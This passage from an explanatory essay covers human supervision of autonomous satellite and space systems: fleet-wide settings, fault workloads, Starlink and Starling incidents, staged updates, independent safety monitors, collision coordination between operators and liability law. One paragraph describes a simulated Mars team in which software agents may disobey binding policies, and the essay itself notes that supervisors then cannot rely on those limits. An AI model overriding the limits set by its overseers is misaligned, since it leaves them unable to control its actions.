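Group-level operation is also possible on the ground. The US Space Force has a prototype called MACHINA for the telescopes that track satellites. According to *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024), an operator enters an objective, such as tracking a certain satellite, with a priority and a time limit. Software agents turn the objective into observation requests, and a scheduler divides these among telescopes around the world, so the operator doesn't have to assign individual telescopes.

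Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed a small group of developers and future users about what would make them trust the system. They also acknowledge that people may be unwilling to hand over some tasks without human approval. The interviews can help designers, but they do not measure whether the telescopes find more with MACHINA than when people schedule them.

On a crewed mission, some of the people are on site. Smets, van Diggelen and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing Human-Agent Teams for Future Space Missions*, studied how astronauts, robots and software agents might work together on Mars, where a signal to mission control can take 22 minutes. They simulated teams in which software checked proposed actions against binding policies.

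This system let agents disobey policies instead of blocking every forbidden action. That could be useful if, for example, an astronaut fainted outside the area where a robot was allowed to go. But a supervisor cannot rely on a policy as an absolute limit, so dangerous actions may need a separate block.

People who write or change such policies are supervising at the group level. If mission control does this while the crew gives direct orders, each handles the decisions it has time to make. Smets and colleagues ran a pilot of their simulation and concluded that researchers could use it to test such teams systematically. The pilot is not evidence that policies would make a real crew safer.

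### The work that remains for each satellite

Suppose each of 10,000 satellites develops one fault a year that needs a person. That is about 27 faults a day. If each takes two hours, the work comes to 55 hours a day, enough for about ten full-time staff. Each person would then cover 1,000 satellites, far more than any fan-out measured with drones. This is possible because most of the fleet needs no attention on a given day. But the work still grows in proportion to the fleet. A fleet of 100,000 satellites, the number SpaceX has applied for, would have about 274 faults a day and need almost 100 staff.

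A single fault can disrupt a whole group of satellites. One of Starling's four satellites leaked propellant and drifted more than 3,000 kilometres from the others. The team had to design a new plan in which the other three moved towards it. The stray satellite's ground radio later failed too, but NASA says the team could still reach it through another member of the swarm.

Some decisions about individual satellites follow a policy for the whole fleet. SpaceX retires satellites when long-term forecasts suggest that their hardware may become unreliable, and accepts that many would never have failed. SatNews' *SpaceX Controlled-Deorbit Report Discloses Decommissioning of 260 Starlink Satellites Over Six Months* (2026) counts 260 disposals in six months, or about ten a week. SpaceX lists the same number of satellites as having re-entered the atmosphere. On 8 March 2026 alone, it began lowering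 more than 40 others.

A fault in one satellite can also indicate a problem in others. When a Starlink satellite stopped responding in March 2026, someone had to examine it before SpaceX could change the rest. SpaceX suspected the satellite's hardware, removed the sensitive components from future designs and released software to prevent similar failures.

### When every satellite has the wrong setting

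A supervisor who controls a fleet through one number can also affect every satellite with one mistake. Suppose she enters the collision threshold as 3 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10 million. No encounter in the hypothetical fleet is that dangerous, so all 10,000 satellites stop avoiding collisions, and the expected number of collisions rises from 0.2 to 0.9 a year. If she corrects the error after a day, the extra chance of a collision is only about 1 in 500. She should notice quickly, because the daily number of manoeuvres drops from about 880 to zero.

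Other mistakes leave less time to correct them. If an update turned every satellite's solar panels away from the Sun, the batteries could run down within hours. If the threshold were far too low, the satellites would waste fuel that nobody could replace.

A shared source of information can cause the same problem as a shared setting. SpaceX reports 22 missed manoeuvres in six months, in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended. In 19 cases, the forecasts for the other object were late, inconsistent or inaccurate. In the other three, Space-Track.org was temporarily unavailable and the warning arrived too late. None of the 22 was a collision, and such cases are rare, at about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. But a longer Space-Track.org outage could leave the whole fleet without warnings, even if the supervisor had chosen the threshold well.

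Operators can limit such errors by making changes in stages. The supervisor might send a new setting to ten satellites, then 100, then 1,000, and stop if anything goes wrong. This would quickly reveal a problem with the solar panels, but it would be a poor test of whether the threshold is safe, because 100 satellites in the hypothetical fleet would face a risk greater than 1 in 10,000 only about once every five weeks.

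Simulation is better for rare events. The supervisor can replay a year of past warnings with the new threshold and count the manoeuvres and the remaining risks. The Starling team tested its commands on a ground simulator that included real hardware before sending them to the spacecraft. But a simulator can contain its designers' mistakes, and the team found the timing fault in Starling's manoeuvre software only when they ran it in orbit with the controls disconnected.

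A separate monitor on each machine can provide another check. Hobbs and Li describe one used on F-16 fighters, where the pilot flies the aircraft and simple software takes over only when it is about to hit the ground. The system has saved 13 pilots since 2014. A similar monitor on a satellite could block any manoeuvre above a fixed change in speed, even if the fleet's settings allowed it. The monitor has to be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, since an error in it would also affect every satellite.

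Manual recovery works best for small groups. Starling's operators could steer the formation from the ground when the software failed. If 10,000 satellites each needed five minutes of a person's time, 20 operators would take almost 42 hours to recover them all. A large fleet, like the 100 drones, needs a single command that restores the previous setting, and enough staff to handle the satellites that do not respond. Neither measure would help a satellite that had already collided or run out of fuel.

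### Fleets with different owners

A supervisor's settings apply only to her own fleet. If two operators' satellites approach each other and both move automatically, they could dodge to the same side, like the drones in a livelock. If each operator expects the other to move, both satellites may stay on course.

SpaceX divides responsibility for avoiding collisions by time. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, that operator usually agrees to move early if necessary, and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter. If the first manoeuvre fails or is not enough, the Starlink satellite can still move. With this agreement, the operators don't have to discuss every encounter. Outside such agreements, other operators moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in six months.

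The arrangement depends on operators telling one another where their satellites are going. SpaceX complains that many provide no forecasts or contact details, and that some forecasts describe physically impossible paths. One Chinese satellite caused 1,809 Starlink manoeuvres in the half-year. SpaceX has an interest in blaming others, and few operators publish comparable figures, but SpaceX also reports its own missed manoeuvres.

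Starling's test with Starlink used a more general solution, a shared service to which operators send their planned paths. The service warns them of close approaches and lets one of them accept responsibility for moving. Miller and colleagues explain that arranging manoeuvres by hand, the older method, is becoming unworkable as orbits fill up. People must still agree on the rules for the new method, including what happens when both sides refuse to move.

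Lewis thinks the only safe way to manage several large constellations is to keep their orbits apart. This would avoid most negotiations, but the first company to occupy an altitude could shut out the rest. People would have to decide who gets which orbit, and no single operator has the authority to do that.

### Who is liable for damage

Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for their companies' activities in space and must authorise and continually supervise them. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay if the satellite harms someone on the ground or hits an aircraft in flight, whether or not anyone was at fault. If the satellite damages another state's satellite in orbit, the launching state is liable only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault.

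The state's liability for damage on the ground therefore depends little on whether a person approved the re-entry or software started it. The level of supervision could matter a great deal for a collision in orbit, because an accident is harder to trace to a shared setting than to an order. Investigators would have to ask whether the threshold was reasonable, whether the software applied it correctly and whether the other operator's forecast was accurate.

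A state may still be able to prove fault, especially if the operator has kept records of its settings and tests. SpaceX could point out that its threshold is over 300 times stricter than the industry standard, but that defence would be weaker if a careless update caused the collision. It may be hard to show that either side was at fault when two automatic systems have both followed their own rules.

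Compensation also cannot remove the fragments, so governments have a reason to examine group settings before an accident. Sgobba wants companies to tell regulators before launch how many manoeuvres a constellation will need each year, and whether its satellites carry enough fuel and automation to perform them. SpaceX already reports its manoeuvres and failures to the FCC under commitments attached to its licences, and wants the same rules for every operator. A regulator with these figures for all fleets could judge their combined risk, which no operator can see from its own satellites alone.
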